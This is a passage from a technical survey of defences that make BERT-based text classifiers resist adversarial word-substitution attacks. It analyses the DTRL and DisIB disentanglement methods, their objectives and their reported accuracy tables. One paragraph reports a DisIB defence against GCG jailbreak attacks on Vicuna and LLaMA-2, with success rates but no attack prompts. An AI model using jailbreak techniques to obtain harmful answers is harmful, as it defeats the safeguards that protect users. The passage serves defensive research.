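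Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sorted the units inside adversarially trained image networks. For each image, they learned how much noise they could add to each unit with the network still predicting the right class, and counted the units above a threshold as robust. One CIFAR-10 network classified 79.7% of clean images correctly with all its units and 99.9% with only the robust ones, and its accuracy with only the robust units hardly fell under attack. However, the sorting used each image's true label, so the choice of units can reveal the correct class. A classifier in use has no such labels, so this method is useful for analysing networks but not as a defence.

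*Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method for image classifiers that separates out and removes the features specific to attacked images.

### Why the branches need labels

Making two branches independent does not determine what goes into each. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose two independent standard normal factors, a and b, generate the data. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, and together they determine a and b. A method that has only the data can't determine which pair produced it, even though changing a alone changes both mixtures. For any set of two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many such mixtures.

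Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 image models with six separation methods. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not tell which models had separated the factors well without knowing the true factors. Separation therefore needs some assumption or label from outside the data.

Zhao and Mao cite this result as their reason for giving each branch a label. The labels determine which branch is which, but they mark whole texts as attacked or clean, not individual features as brittle or robust, and a clean text contains both kinds of feature.

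### From a distance to an objective

The derivation closely follows Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, who separated the style of a sentence from its content in order to generate text. It starts from the variation of information, a distance between two random variables:

VI(U;V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2 I(U;V)

The distance is zero when each variable determines the other. Two independent coin flips, with 1 bit of entropy each, are 2 bits apart. As with any distance, a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. With X for the text, Zr for the kept branch and Zn for the discarded branch, this means that

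VI(X;Zr) + VI(X;Zn) ≥ VI(Zr;Zn)

Zhao and Mao treat the difference between the two sides as the degree of disentanglement, which training should bring down to zero. When they substitute the definition of VI, the entropies of the branches cancel:

gap = 2H(X) + 2 [ I(Zr;Zn) − I(X;Zr) − I(X;Zn) ]

Training can't change H(X), so reducing the gap means reducing the expression in brackets. This algebra is correct, but the gap doesn't measure separation. Cheng and colleagues claim that it is zero only when two independent branches divide the text's information between them. But it is also zero when both branches are complete copies of the text, because all three distances are then zero. If each branch is a fixed function of the text, the gap equals 2H(X|Zr,Zn), twice the information about the text that the two branches together lose.

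The next step brings in the labels. Y is the task label and Y′ records whether a text is natural or adversarial. By the data-processing inequality, a branch that gets all its information from the text can't tell us more about a label than it does about the text:

I(X;Zr) ≥ I(Zr;Y) and I(X;Zn) ≥ I(Zn;Y′)

Zhao and Mao replace the larger quantities with the smaller ones, which gives the objective that DTRL minimises:

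I(Zr;Zn) − I(Zr;Y) − I(Zn;Y′)

This is at least as large as the expression in brackets, so it is an upper bound on the gap. The paper's justification needs a small correction, because it assumes the chain text → branch → label, which doesn't imply these inequalities in general. The inequalities do follow from the chain that Cheng and colleagues use, branch → text → label, in which the branch is related to the label only through the text. X also has to include both clean and attacked texts, because otherwise Y′ would never vary.

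To compare the gap with the final objective, suppose that a text contains only two independent bits, its class and whether someone attacked it.

| Kept branch holds | Discarded branch holds | Gap (bits) | Final objective (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Attack | 0 | −2 |
| Both | Both | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Attack | Class | 0 | 0 |
| Class | Class | 2 | 0 |

The gap is the same for the first four arrangements, but the final objective is lowest for the intended one. The labels and the penalty on shared information therefore favour separation, and the argument from distances adds little.

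Zhao and Mao acknowledge that their approximations make the bound loose. The MR training set and its attacked versions contain about 26,000 texts, so H(X) is about 14.7 bits if all the texts are equally likely. The two labels together have less than 2 bits of entropy. Even a perfect score on the objective would therefore guarantee only that the gap is at most about 25 bits, when its largest possible value is about 29.

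Replacing I(X;Zn) also changes what the discarded branch must hold. Cheng and colleagues trained their content branch to reconstruct the sentence, so it had to keep most of the sentence's information. DTRL's discarded branch needs only enough information to recognise an attack, so it can omit cues that don't help with that.

### Estimating the three terms

A classifier is enough to bound two of the terms, I(Zr;Y) and I(Zn;Y′), from below. As with the information bottleneck, I(Zr;Y) is at least H(Y) + E[log q(Y|Zr)], where q is a classifier that predicts Y from Zr. Reducing the cross-entropy of q raises this bound. The same holds for Zn and Y′.

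The equations in the DTRL paper reverse the conditional probability. They use q(Zr|Y), the probability of the branch's value given the label, but still add H(Y). Suppose 1,000 equally likely texts, half of them positive, each have a different branch value. Even with the true probabilities, the printed formula gives log₂(1/500) + 1, or about −8 bits, although the branch carries 1 bit about the label. Cheng and colleagues write the bound correctly. The mistake doesn't affect training, because DTRL's algorithm uses ordinary classifiers and cross-entropy.

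The third term, I(Zr;Zn), is the average logarithm of a ratio:

p(zr,zn) / [ p(zr) p(zn) ]

The numerator is how often two branch values occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if the branches were independent. Neither is easy to compute for vectors, so DTRL uses the density-ratio trick, which trains a classifier to estimate their ratio. DTRL pairs the two branch values from each text in a batch, then shuffles the batch to make false pairs, in which the kept value comes from one text and the discarded value from another. The classifier, called a discriminator, learns to output the probability d that a pair is shuffled. If real and shuffled pairs are equally common and the discriminator is as good as possible, the ratio is (1 − d)/d.

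For example, suppose each branch holds one balanced yes-or-no value and the two values agree in 90% of texts. Each of the two agreeing pairs makes up 45% of true pairs and 25% of shuffled ones, so d is 0.357 and the ratio is 1.8. Each disagreeing pair makes up 5% of true pairs and 25% of shuffled ones, so d is 0.833 and the ratio is 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over true pairs, is 0.531 bits, the same mutual information as between the word-of-praise feature and the label. If the branches were independent, d would be 0.5 for every pair and the estimate would be zero.

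DTRL adjusts the branches without calculating this estimate. It trains them to make the discriminator classify true pairs as shuffled, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell the two apart. The printed formula for the overall loss has the wrong sign here, so the discriminator would maximise its own error, which has no upper limit. The algorithm has the discriminator minimise this error, as the method requires.

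A discriminator at 50% accuracy does not prove that the branches are independent, because a weak discriminator may miss information they share. Cheng and colleagues had used an upper bound to estimate the corresponding term, because they considered the usual lower bounds unsuitable for a quantity that training is supposed to reduce. DTRL does not use an upper bound. In Zhao and Mao's tests on MR, accuracy under DeepWordBug was low and unstable with small batches and consistently better with large ones. They attribute this to DTRL's estimate, which depends on shuffling within a batch.

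The representation may also differ between training and use. Zhao and Mao mention the reparameterisation trick, a way of training through random noise, but they don't say whether the noise remains at test time. This could matter because the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested made the noisy values less correlated with one another, while the mean values that serve as the representation generally became more correlated.

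### How training proceeds

Before training DTRL, Zhao and Mao used DeepWordBug and TextFooler to attack an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on the training texts. They fine-tuned the MR model themselves and used ready-made models from the TextAttack toolkit for SST-2 and SNLI. For SST-2, whose original training set has about 67,000 texts, the two attacks produced 51,501 and 59,072 adversarial examples. On average, the attacks changed around a third of the words. Changes this large should make attacked text easy to recognise, and they make it more likely that a text's correct label has changed.

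Each branch has a three-layer encoder, which reduces BERT's 768 numbers to 32 (24 for SST-2), followed by a one-layer classifier. After a short warm-up for the classifiers and the discriminator, each training step has two updates.

For the first update, DTRL draws a batch of task data, passes it through BERT and the kept branch, and computes the cross-entropy for the task label. It then draws a second batch that mixes clean and attacked texts and passes it through both branches. The discarded branch's classifier predicts whether each text is natural or adversarial, and DTRL computes a second cross-entropy from these predictions. It adds the two losses and a penalty that is lower when the discriminator misclassifies the true pairs as shuffled. It then adjusts BERT, both encoders and both classifiers to reduce the total.

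In the second update, DTRL shuffles the pairs from the mixed batch and adjusts only the discriminator. After training, it no longer uses the discriminator or the discarded branch.

This procedure could affect robustness even if it failed to separate the features. Both branches share one BERT, so learning to detect attacks also changes the representation that the kept branch receives. The kept branch is also far narrower than BERT's sentence vector. Zhang and colleagues found that a narrow layer made BERT harder to fool, up to a point. Zhao and Mao similarly found that wider branches were more accurate on clean text but less robust when they became too wide. They attribute the drop in robustness to the difficulty of estimating mutual information in many dimensions, but the narrowness itself may help.

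It is also unclear which texts the kept branch learns from. The paper defines the task data as the original training texts, but its ablation study describes DTRL without the second classifier and the discriminator as ordinary adversarial data augmentation. That would mean the task data also include attacked texts with their correct labels.

The length of DTRL's training is also uncertain. According to the paper, every method trained for ten passes through SST-2, but the settings listed for DTRL give 400 steps of 64 texts each, which is less than half of one pass.

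### Results on three datasets

Zhao and Mao compared DTRL with seven other models, all based on BERT. ADA is adversarial data augmentation. ASCC and TA-VAT use adversarial training. ASCC perturbs a word within the space between its synonyms' vectors, and TA-VAT limits the perturbation of each word separately. VIBERT and InfoBERT use information bottlenecks, and DisenIB separates features by reconstructing the input. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean text, under the DeepWordBug attack and under the TextFooler attack, in that order.

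| Model | SST-2 | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.4 / 17.7 / 4.4 | 86.5 / 15.3 / 4.4 | 89.1 / 6.6 / 1.7 |
| VIBERT | 92.7 / 19.8 / 5.6 | 88.0 / 13.6 / 5.0 | 89.1 / 8.8 / 2.2 |
| ADA | 93.5 / 24.4 / 8.3 | 82.8 / 16.6 / 7.1 | 89.6 / 17.0 / 5.1 |
| ASCC | 88.0 / 23.2 / 5.3 | 84.9 / 16.0 / 4.0 | 82.7 / 12.4 / 3.9 |
| TA-VAT | 92.8 / 20.5 / 7.8 | 89.4 / 19.9 / 7.2 | 88.7 / 12.9 / 3.6 |
| InfoBERT | 93.0 / 19.2 / 9.9 | 88.4 / 17.9 / 6.1 | 90.2 / 7.9 / 2.9 |
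| DisenIB | 90.2 / 29.8 / 8.7 | 85.0 / 20.9 / 8.5 | 86.7 / 13.9 / 7.3 |
| DTRL | 92.2 / 40.8 / 17.8 | 87.0 / 35.0 / 19.3 | 89.7 / 24.1 / 14.6 |

DTRL leads the next best model by 7 to 14 points under both attacks on every dataset, with almost the same clean accuracy as BERT. These are each method's best results after a search over settings, with the models selected on the test set, but DTRL's lead is consistent. DTRL still gets most attacked texts wrong. On SST-2, TextFooler succeeds against DTRL 81% of the time and against BERT 95% of the time.

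ADA is the most informative comparison for DTRL because, unlike the other models, both train on examples from the two attacks used in the test. On SST-2, DTRL scores 16 points higher than ADA under DeepWordBug and 9.5 points higher under TextFooler, so the training examples alone don't explain its advantage.

VIBERT's poor results are weaker evidence against compression than they seem, because the comparison probably did not test strong compression. Zhao and Mao tried values of β up to 0.01, while Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 for their IB layer and found that accuracy under attack at first rose with β. The two implementations may, however, scale the penalty differently.

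Zhao and Mao also examined which words influenced the prediction in three sentences where an attack fooled BERT but not DTRL. When TextFooler changed "hopelessly monotonous" to "lethally fanfare", DTRL still labelled the review negative with a rounded probability of 1.00. BERT had relied mainly on a few words, while most words contributed to DTRL's prediction. Three chosen examples are little evidence, but they suggest a different explanation from the one in the paper. A classifier that relies on many words can still predict correctly when an attack changes one or two of them, even if it has not discarded any non-robust features.

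In 2024, Zhao and Mao published a journal version with Daniel Zeng. Its abstract describes the same objective and the same conclusion, that discarding non-robust features is critical for robustness.

### What independence fails to exclude

DTRL's objective can favour a brittle feature in the kept branch even if the classifiers and the discriminator estimate all three terms exactly. The bottleneck example has a robust feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and a brittle one that matches it 95% of the time but that the attacker always flips. Positive and negative texts are equally common, so the brittle feature is positive in half of the clean texts, and it is still positive in half of them after the attacker has flipped every value. It therefore carries no information about whether a text has been attacked, and a discarded branch that detects attacks perfectly is independent of the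 brittle feature.

Suppose that the kept branch learns the task from clean texts, and that clean and attacked texts are equally common in the mixed batches. If the kept branch holds only the robust feature, the objective is −0.531 − 1 = −1.531 bits. With only the brittle feature, it is −1.714 bits. Holding both features would partly reveal whether a text was attacked, because they agree in 86% of clean texts but only 14% of attacked ones. The branches would then share 0.416 bits, and the objective would be −1.413 bits. The objective is therefore lowest when the kept branch holds only the brittle feature, and the penalty on shared information discourages adding the robust one.

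If the task data also include as many attacked texts as unattacked ones, all correctly labeled, the brittle feature matches the label only half the time and is useless on its own. Training then favors the robust feature in the kept branch. But this protection comes from training the classifier on correctly labeled attacked texts, which augmentation does without a second branch.

Even then, the classifier might use the brittle feature. BERT could detect that a text has been attacked and reverse the flipped value before passing it on. The corrected feature would match the label 95% of the time on both clean and attacked texts and be independent of the attack label. A kept branch that used this corrected feature would score better than one that used the robust feature, but it would fail against any attack that BERT didn't detect.

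Real attacks leave traces, so a brittle cue usually gives some information about whether a text has been attacked. In the earlier example of "slow" and "unhurried", "slow" appears in 80 of the 2,000 clean reviews and in 30 after the attack. Whether the word appears gives about 0.008 bits of information about the label in the clean reviews and about 0.004 bits about whether a review was attacked. If the discarded branch holds only the attack label, a kept branch that held only this word would be penalised by at most about 0.004 bits, so the objective would still favour keeping it.

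The penalty could still plausibly help. Attacked texts contain many misspellings and rare words, and BERT may react to these unpredictably. Discouraging the kept branch from carrying signs of an attack could make it less sensitive to them. The branch would then discard the oddities that DeepWordBug and TextFooler introduce but keep many of the predictive cues that they remove.

Zhao and Mao's plot suggests that the branches are not independent in practice. They attacked 300 test reviews from MR and plotted both branches with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors in a two-dimensional picture. The discarded branch grouped the texts mainly by whether they were natural or adversarial. The kept branch separated positive from negative reviews, but it also grouped them by natural and adversarial, so both branches seem to contain information about whether a text was attacked. Zhao and Mao acknowledge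 some overlap and suggest that a better estimate of mutual information could improve robustness. They also describe the figures as cherry-picked from many t-SNE settings, so the plot is weak evidence about how much information the branches share.

DTRL has no term that directly stops the kept branch from revealing an attack. Yang and colleagues included one for images by training the kept branch to fool a classifier that detects attacks. They prove that, in the ideal case, this makes the kept branch's values follow the same distribution for clean and attacked images. The feature that an attacker always flips would still satisfy this condition, since flipping it leaves its overall distribution unchanged. Their method rules out such a feature only because it is also trained to predict the correct classes of attacked images.

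They also tested what each branch held by recombining the branches of clean and attacked digits. A standard classifier that they had fine-tuned on such combinations was 99.3% accurate when both branches came from clean images, 99.0% when only the kept branch came from an attacked image, and 95.8% when only the discarded branch did. Most of the disturbance had therefore gone into the discarded branch, as they intended. Zhao and Mao report no comparable test for text.

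## Separating features by reconstructing the input

DTRL needs attacked texts to train its discarded branch, so what the branch learns depends on the attacks used to make them. Another method uses only ordinary labelled data and trains the discarded branch to hold whatever a network would need, besides the label, to reconstruct the input. For a review, the kept branch should then hold the verdict, and the discarded branch should hold the subject and phrasing.

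Pan, Niu and colleagues developed this method for images in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2020) and called it DisenIB. Xu, Yang and colleagues adapted it to text as DisIB in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense* (2025). In their tests, DisIB withstood attacks better than the IB layer in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

### Does compression have to lose useful information?

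Pan and colleagues begin with a criticism of the ordinary bottleneck objective, −I(T;Y) + β · I(X;T). They present a theorem that T always carries less information about the label as β increases, so that any compression makes predictions worse. The earlier example of a robust and a brittle feature does behave this way. At β = 0.3, T keeps only the brittle feature and loses the 0.115 bits about the label that the robust one would add. Pan and colleagues want *maximum compression* instead, in which T keeps everything about the label and nothing else:

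I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y)

As stated, the theorem fails when the input fully determines the label, which is the case they analyse. T can't carry more information about the label than about the input, so for any β between 0 and 1 the objective is at least −(1 − β) · H(Y). A T that simply copies the label reaches this minimum for every such β and loses no information about the label. The proof assumes that the best T can be adjusted slightly in any direction, but a T that copies the label has probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which can only move one way. In this case, the ordinary bottleneck and DisenIB have the same ideal solution.

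The criticism is stronger in practice, because networks train on bounds instead of the exact quantities. The ten digits in MNIST have an entropy of about 2.30 nats. Pan and colleagues tuned four kinds of bottleneck until T carried that much information about the image. On test images, these bottlenecks kept between 1.95 and 1.99 nats of information about the digit, while DisenIB kept 2.17.

### How reconstruction forces a separation

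DisenIB and DisIB minimise the same objective. With R for the kept branch and N for the discarded branch, it is

−I(Y;R) − I(X;N,Y) + I(N;R)

The first term rewards the kept branch for predicting the label. The second rewards the discarded branch for encoding the information about the input that the label lacks, so that this branch and the label together determine the input. The third penalises information that the branches share. Both methods estimate this shared information with a discriminator, as DTRL does.

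Suppose that a review contains only two independent bits, its verdict and whether the film is a comedy.

| Kept branch holds | Discarded branch holds | Objective (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Comedy or not | −3 |
| Both | Comedy or not | −2 |
| Both | Nothing | −2 |
| Verdict | Both | −2 |
| Comedy or not | Verdict | −1 |

The training loss is lowest when the two branches divide the information as intended. If the kept branch also encodes the genre, either it overlaps with the discarded branch or the discarded branch cannot help reconstruct the review. The reconstruction term makes the discarded branch encode the irrelevant information, and the overlap penalty then removes that information from the kept branch. No term directly limits what the kept branch retains about the input.

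Pan and colleagues prove that as the objective approaches its minimum, the kept branch approaches maximum compression. The proof again assumes that the input determines the label. On MNIST test images, the kept branch carried 2.71 nats of information about the image, close to the ideal 2.30. Two earlier separation methods carried 9.60 and 10.17. Pan and colleagues also rebuilt digits from the kept branch of one image and the discarded branch of another. The rebuilt images generally showed the digit from the first image with features such as stroke thickness from the second.

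In the same paper, Pan and colleagues tested robustness with a one-step gradient attack. When each pixel could change by 0.2, DisenIB was 80.0% accurate on MNIST, and the best of the four bottlenecks compared with it was 24.5% accurate. This is weak evidence, because the comparison did not include an undefended network, and Korshunova and colleagues later found that one-step attacks can make bottlenecks look more robust than they are. Pan and colleagues also attribute DisenIB's robustness to the label information it retains, whereas the text defences attribute theirs to discarding brittle features.

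### Adapting the method to text

Xu and colleagues train DisIB in these steps:

1. An encoder based on a pretrained model such as BERT turns the text into a vector. DisIB adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 to each number, which gives the kept representation R.
2. A decoder predicts the label from R, and its cross-entropy is the first part of the loss.
3. A separate encoder processes the same text. DisIB adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to its output, which gives the discarded representation N.
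4. A network called the reconstructor receives N and the correct label and tries to rebuild the input. Its squared error is the second part of the loss.
5. A discriminator like DTRL's discourages R and N from sharing information.

At inference, DisIB uses only the first encoder and the decoder, so the reconstructor can depend on the correct label, which is unknown for a new text.

A variational bottleneck learns the standard deviations of its noise and penalizes the network for precision, whereas DisIB fixes the standard deviations and doesn't penalize large values. If the encoder makes its outputs ten times larger, a standard deviation of 30 has the same effect as 3 had before. So the noise doesn't cap the information in R unless the encoder's design limits the size of its outputs. The noise still forces the decoder to give the same answer over a range of values. Xu and colleagues found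 that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack fell when the kept branch's noise was too low or too high, much as Zhang and colleagues had found for accuracy under attack when they varied β.

### What an average of word embeddings leaves out

An image reconstructor can output pixel values, and we can measure how far they are from the original ones. Words are discrete, so Xu and colleagues train the reconstructor to predict the average of the embeddings of all the words in the text, which is continuous.

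The average embedding doesn't depend on word order, so "the film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good" have the same average, although they express opposite opinions. Adding BERT's position vectors to the embeddings would not help, because the average of the position vectors doesn't depend on word order either.

The average also contains little information about any one word in a long text. Xu and colleagues count an average of 238 words per IMDB review. Replacing one word in a review of that length moves the average embedding by 1/238 of the distance between the old and new words' embeddings, which changes the squared error by about 1/57,000 of the squared distance. In a 17-word SST-2 sentence, the error changes by about 1/289 of the squared distance. Synonyms usually have similar embeddings, so swapping them changes the error even less. Training on this error therefore does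 little to make the discarded branch record whether a reviewer wrote "slow" or "unhurried", which is the kind of detail a synonym attack changes.

Rebuilding only the average weakens the mechanism that is supposed to clean the kept branch. Suppose the review has a third independent bit, which records the order of its clauses and has nothing to do with the verdict. The average doesn't depend on this bit, so the discarded branch can leave it out. The kept branch can then hold the bit without overlapping with the discarded branch, and the objective has the same value whether it does or not. Rebuilding the average still raises a lower bound on I(X;N,Y), because the average is a function of the text. But the bound is loose, and Pan and colleagues' guarantee requires the discarded branch and the label to determine nearly the whole input.

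### Results under attack

Xu and colleagues attacked 500 texts from IMDB and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. Each cell gives percent accuracy for undefended BERT, the IB layer and DisIB, in that order.

| | AG News | SST-2 | MR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8 / 95.1 / 94.5 | 91.6 / 91.5 / 91.2 | 83.9 / 84.2 / 84.2 | 92.2 / 93.8 / 93.5 |
| TextFooler | 18.0 / 70.8 / 78.0 | 5.6 / 24.2 / 29.1 | 8.7 / 20.6 / 31.4 | 1.2 / 57.4 / 71.6 |
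| TextBugger | 43.1 / 62.7 / 76.2 | 27.5 / 40.0 / 43.9 | 31.3 / 34.2 / 40.7 | 9.0 / 56.4 / 70.2 |
| DeepWordBug | 34.6 / 59.4 / 69.3 | 17.1 / 31.0 / 40.4 | 18.8 / 28.9 / 49.6 | 32.8 / 65.2 / 73.0 |
| PWWS | 38.9 / 73.5 / 80.6 | 12.9 / 32.4 / 36.0 | 16.0 / 25.2 / 43.0 | 1.8 / 53.2 / 46.8 |

DisIB leads the IB layer by 9 points on average, and its clean accuracy is about the same. It also scored higher than DTRL in all 16 combinations. Short texts remain easy to attack, and TextFooler still succeeds on about two thirds of the SST-2 sentences that DisIB had classified correctly.

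The exception is PWWS on IMDB, where DisIB trails the IB layer by 6.4 points. With 500 reviews, that gap is about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. DisIB leads by 17.8 points under the same attack on MR, so PWWS is not a general weakness of the method. Xu and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

DisIB's lead over the IB layer depends on the underlying model. With RoBERTa on AG News, DisIB scored 75.9% under TextFooler and the IB layer 75.5%, while under DeepWordBug DisIB scored 67.3% and the IB layer 59.6%. With DistilBERT, DisIB scored 78.2% under TextFooler and the IB layer 3.8%. However, the IB layer's clean accuracy was only 43.5%, so its training had evidently failed and the two methods can't be fairly compared on this model. DTRL is a better comparison for DistilBERT, with a clean accuracy of 93.9% and 59.5% under TextFooler.

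Xu and colleagues report two more tests in the appendix. In the first, which used a gradient-based attack called A2T, DisIB was 56.8% accurate on MR, compared with 50.5% for the IB layer and 47.9% for DTRL. The second compared DisIB with FAT, a fast form of adversarial training. DisIB did much better on AG News, but on IMDB it led by only 0.8 points under TextFooler and trailed by 4.8 points under TextBugger.

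Xu and colleagues also applied DisIB to two 2023 chat models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They trained it on adversarial prompts to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. The automated attack GCG succeeded 100% of the time against undefended Vicuna, 74% with the IB layer and 72% with DisIB. Against LLaMA-2, the rates were 32%, 28% and 24%, in the same order.

Reconstruction has not always worked this well on text. In Zhao and Mao's tests, DisenIB scored less than 9% under TextFooler on both SST-2 and MR, far below DisIB's results. However, undefended BERT was nearly as easy to fool in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from how the researchers implemented, trained or tested them, and the noise is one possible cause.

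### Why useful features can't be in the discarded branch

Xu and colleagues describe the information in the discarded branch as irrelevant to predicting the label and call it non-robust. But a useful non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be irrelevant in this sense.

Pan and colleagues prove that the discarded branch's information about the label goes to zero as the objective approaches its minimum. They also trained a classifier to recognise MNIST digits from the discarded branch, and it was 10.1% accurate, no better than guessing. If the branch is independent of the label, then so is every function of it. The better the separation works, the more certain it is that the discarded branch contains no useful non-robust features.

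They may well be in the kept one. The table compares three arrangements for the earlier example, in which the robust feature matches the label 90% of the time and the brittle feature 95%.

| Kept branch holds | Discarded branch holds | Bits about the label in the kept branch | Objective (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | Nothing | 0.829 | −1.658 |
| Robust feature | Whether the two agree | 0.531 | −1.944 |
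| Brittle feature | Whether the two agree | 0.714 | −2.127 |

Whether the two features agree carries no information about the label, but combined with the label it helps considerably in reconstructing both features. It therefore suits the discarded branch well. The objective is lowest when the kept branch holds only the brittle feature, as it was for DTRL trained on clean task data. The kept branch then loses the 0.115 bits that the robust feature would have added, which is the loss DisenIB was meant to prevent. No kept branch with all 0.829 bits can have an objective below −1.658. Pan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because the two features don't fully determine the label.

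If the input does determine the label, the kept branch should hold only the predicted label, but this doesn't make it robust. A classifier can get the same one-bit prediction from brittle words or from robust ones. If both ways classify every training text correctly, the objective has the same value for both, because it is computed only on unaltered texts.

Xu and colleagues' qualitative evidence has the same problem. They measured how much each word in a set of SST-2 sentences influenced the prediction. In one sentence, DisIB relied on "perfect" and "film", while the IB layer relied only on "film". They treat influential words as robust features and words with little influence as non-robust ones. But influence doesn't indicate robustness, since TextFooler replaces influential words first.

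Xu and colleagues also plotted the kept representations of 520 MR reviews and found that DisIB separated positive from negative reviews more clearly than the IB layer did. A brittle feature that predicts the label would separate them too, so the plot doesn't show that the kept features are robust. Both methods have 84.2% clean accuracy on MR, so the clearer separation didn't improve prediction. They describe the separation as complete, which would be surprising if these were test reviews, since a classifier with this accuracy should get about 82 of the 520 wrong.

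### What discarding irrelevant information could still do

DisIB could make a classifier more robust by removing irrelevant information that an attacker can use. For example, Goh mixes a robust, predictive feature r with noise n that an attacker can shift. DisIB's objective favours keeping r and sending n to the discarded branch, because n helps rebuild the input but carries no information about the label. Discarding n would raise the worst-case correlation from −0.78 to 0.9.

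Some successful attacks, such as those that exploit bugs, may work through such irrelevant details. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made attacks that did not transfer, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. The network returned to the original class for 85.7% of them, compared with 4.5% of ordinary attacks. The non-transferring attacks evidently depended on exact image details that have little to do with the class. A kept branch without such details should give an attacker fewer ways to change the classification. Kuleshov and colleagues found that attacks on text also lose most of their effect on other classifiers, so bugs may account for much of the damage there too.

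This is the best case for DisIB, but it has two limits. First, Crawford and colleagues found hardly any bugs among successful attacks once the attacks could change the pixels more. Text has no exact equivalent, but replacing a word is not a tiny change. Second, Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler mostly replaces words that are typical of the correct class with words that are not, so at least part of its success seems to come from features that DisIB would keep.

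The other limit is that DisIB makes the branches independent only on the training texts. An attack introduces phrases such as "lethally fanfare", which a film reviewer is unlikely to write. The kept branch may ignore irrelevant variation among ordinary reviews, yet its output may still change unpredictably when a phrase like this appears. Training with noise could reduce these changes, but the improvement would then come from the noise, which can also be used to train a classifier without a second branch.

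### Later variations

A brief literature search found no text defence from 2026 that builds directly on DisIB, but other recent methods address some of the same problems. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) deals with wrong labels, which violate the assumption behind Pan and colleagues' guarantee. Its method, LaT-IB, separates clean from noisy label information, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods under both label noise and adversarial attacks. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2026) defends text classifiers without splitting the features. Its method learns where the embeddings of clean texts usually lie, then moves unusual embeddings back towards that region. Unlike DisIB's objective, this method deals directly with inputs that don't resemble the training texts.

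Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, keep the two branches and the discriminator but replace reconstruction. Their method, AdverISF, is designed for accurate prediction on new data when datasets are small, in fields such as materials science, not for resistance to attacks. They point out that without a task, the discarded branch could output random noise, which would be independent of the kept branch without making that branch any cleaner. DisIB avoids this by having the discarded branch help reconstruct the input, whereas AdverISF has it help predict the target, using whatever predictive information the kept branch has missed.

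AdverISF's discarded branch can therefore hold features that predict the label, as a branch for useful non-robust features would have to do. But Ning and colleagues don't treat all of these features as harmful. They pass the discarded representation to another pair of branches, meant to recover weak but useful features that the first pair wrongly discarded.

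## What accuracy under attack does and does not measure

The scores for the IB layer, DTRL and DisIB measure how often a particular search failed to find a rewording that fools the classifier. Another permitted rewording may still fool it, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain if an attacker could try every text in the perturbation set. A higher score can mean that fewer successful rewordings exist, or only that the search is worse at finding them.

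A single sentence can have over 100 million allowed rewordings, and the attacks try very few of them. In Zhang and colleagues' SST-2 tests, TextFooler averaged at most 126 queries per sentence against the information bottleneck layer.

### Attack budgets and caps

An attack's budget is how much of the text it may change and how long it may search. Zhang and colleagues ran their SST-2 tests twice, once letting attacks change at most 15% of the words and once without that cap, though DeepWordBug was still limited to five letter edits. The table shows percent accuracy for undefended BERT and BERT with the IB layer.

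| Attack | With the cap, BERT → IB layer | Without the cap, BERT → IB layer |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 25.3 → 37.6 | 5.6 → 21.1 |
| TextBugger | 35.3 → 46.5 | 27.9 → 39.8 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 20.7 → 32.9 | 6.2 → 20.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 39.2 → 48.4 | 27.4 → 39.1 |

Removing the cap makes the IB layer look less robust, since it withstands TextFooler on about a fifth of the sentences instead of more than a third. But its lead over BERT grows from 12.3 to 15.5 points, and its accuracy is nearly 4 times BERT's instead of 1.5 times. The seven models that Zhang and colleagues compared under TextFooler rank in the same order with or without the cap, from BERT at the bottom to the IB layer at the top.

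The cap also explains most of the differences between papers' results on SST-2. Without it, BERT scores 5.6% under TextFooler in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 4.4% in Zhao and Mao's and 5.6% in Xu and colleagues'. The IB layer scores 21.1% in its own paper and 24.2% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The corresponding scores for DTRL are 17.8% and 17.7%.

Other disagreements are harder to explain. On AG News under TextFooler, InfoBERT scores 65.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 28.2% in Xu and colleagues'. The attack averaged 173 queries per text in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 349 in Xu and colleagues', so it may have run under tighter limits in the former. But the IB layer's results on the same dataset are close in both papers (68.6% and 70.8%, with about 515 queries each). Either the limits on the attack or the training of InfoBERT must have differed, so the IB layer's narrow lead over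 InfoBERT in Zhang and colleagues' AG News results may not reflect a like-for-like comparison.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that attacks with small search budgets can make models seem more robust than they are. The paper studies models that score texts for search engines or for training chatbots, rather than classifiers. Its search tests 256 new candidates at each step, keeps the 16 best altered texts, and continues for up to 512 steps. By comparison, TextFooler keeps one altered text and goes through the words once.

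### Attacks that the defence has trained on

Tamber and colleagues also found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect a model from others. DTRL's results on SST-2 show this pattern. DTRL trained on examples from DeepWordBug and TextFooler, and Zhao and Mao also tested it against four other attacks.

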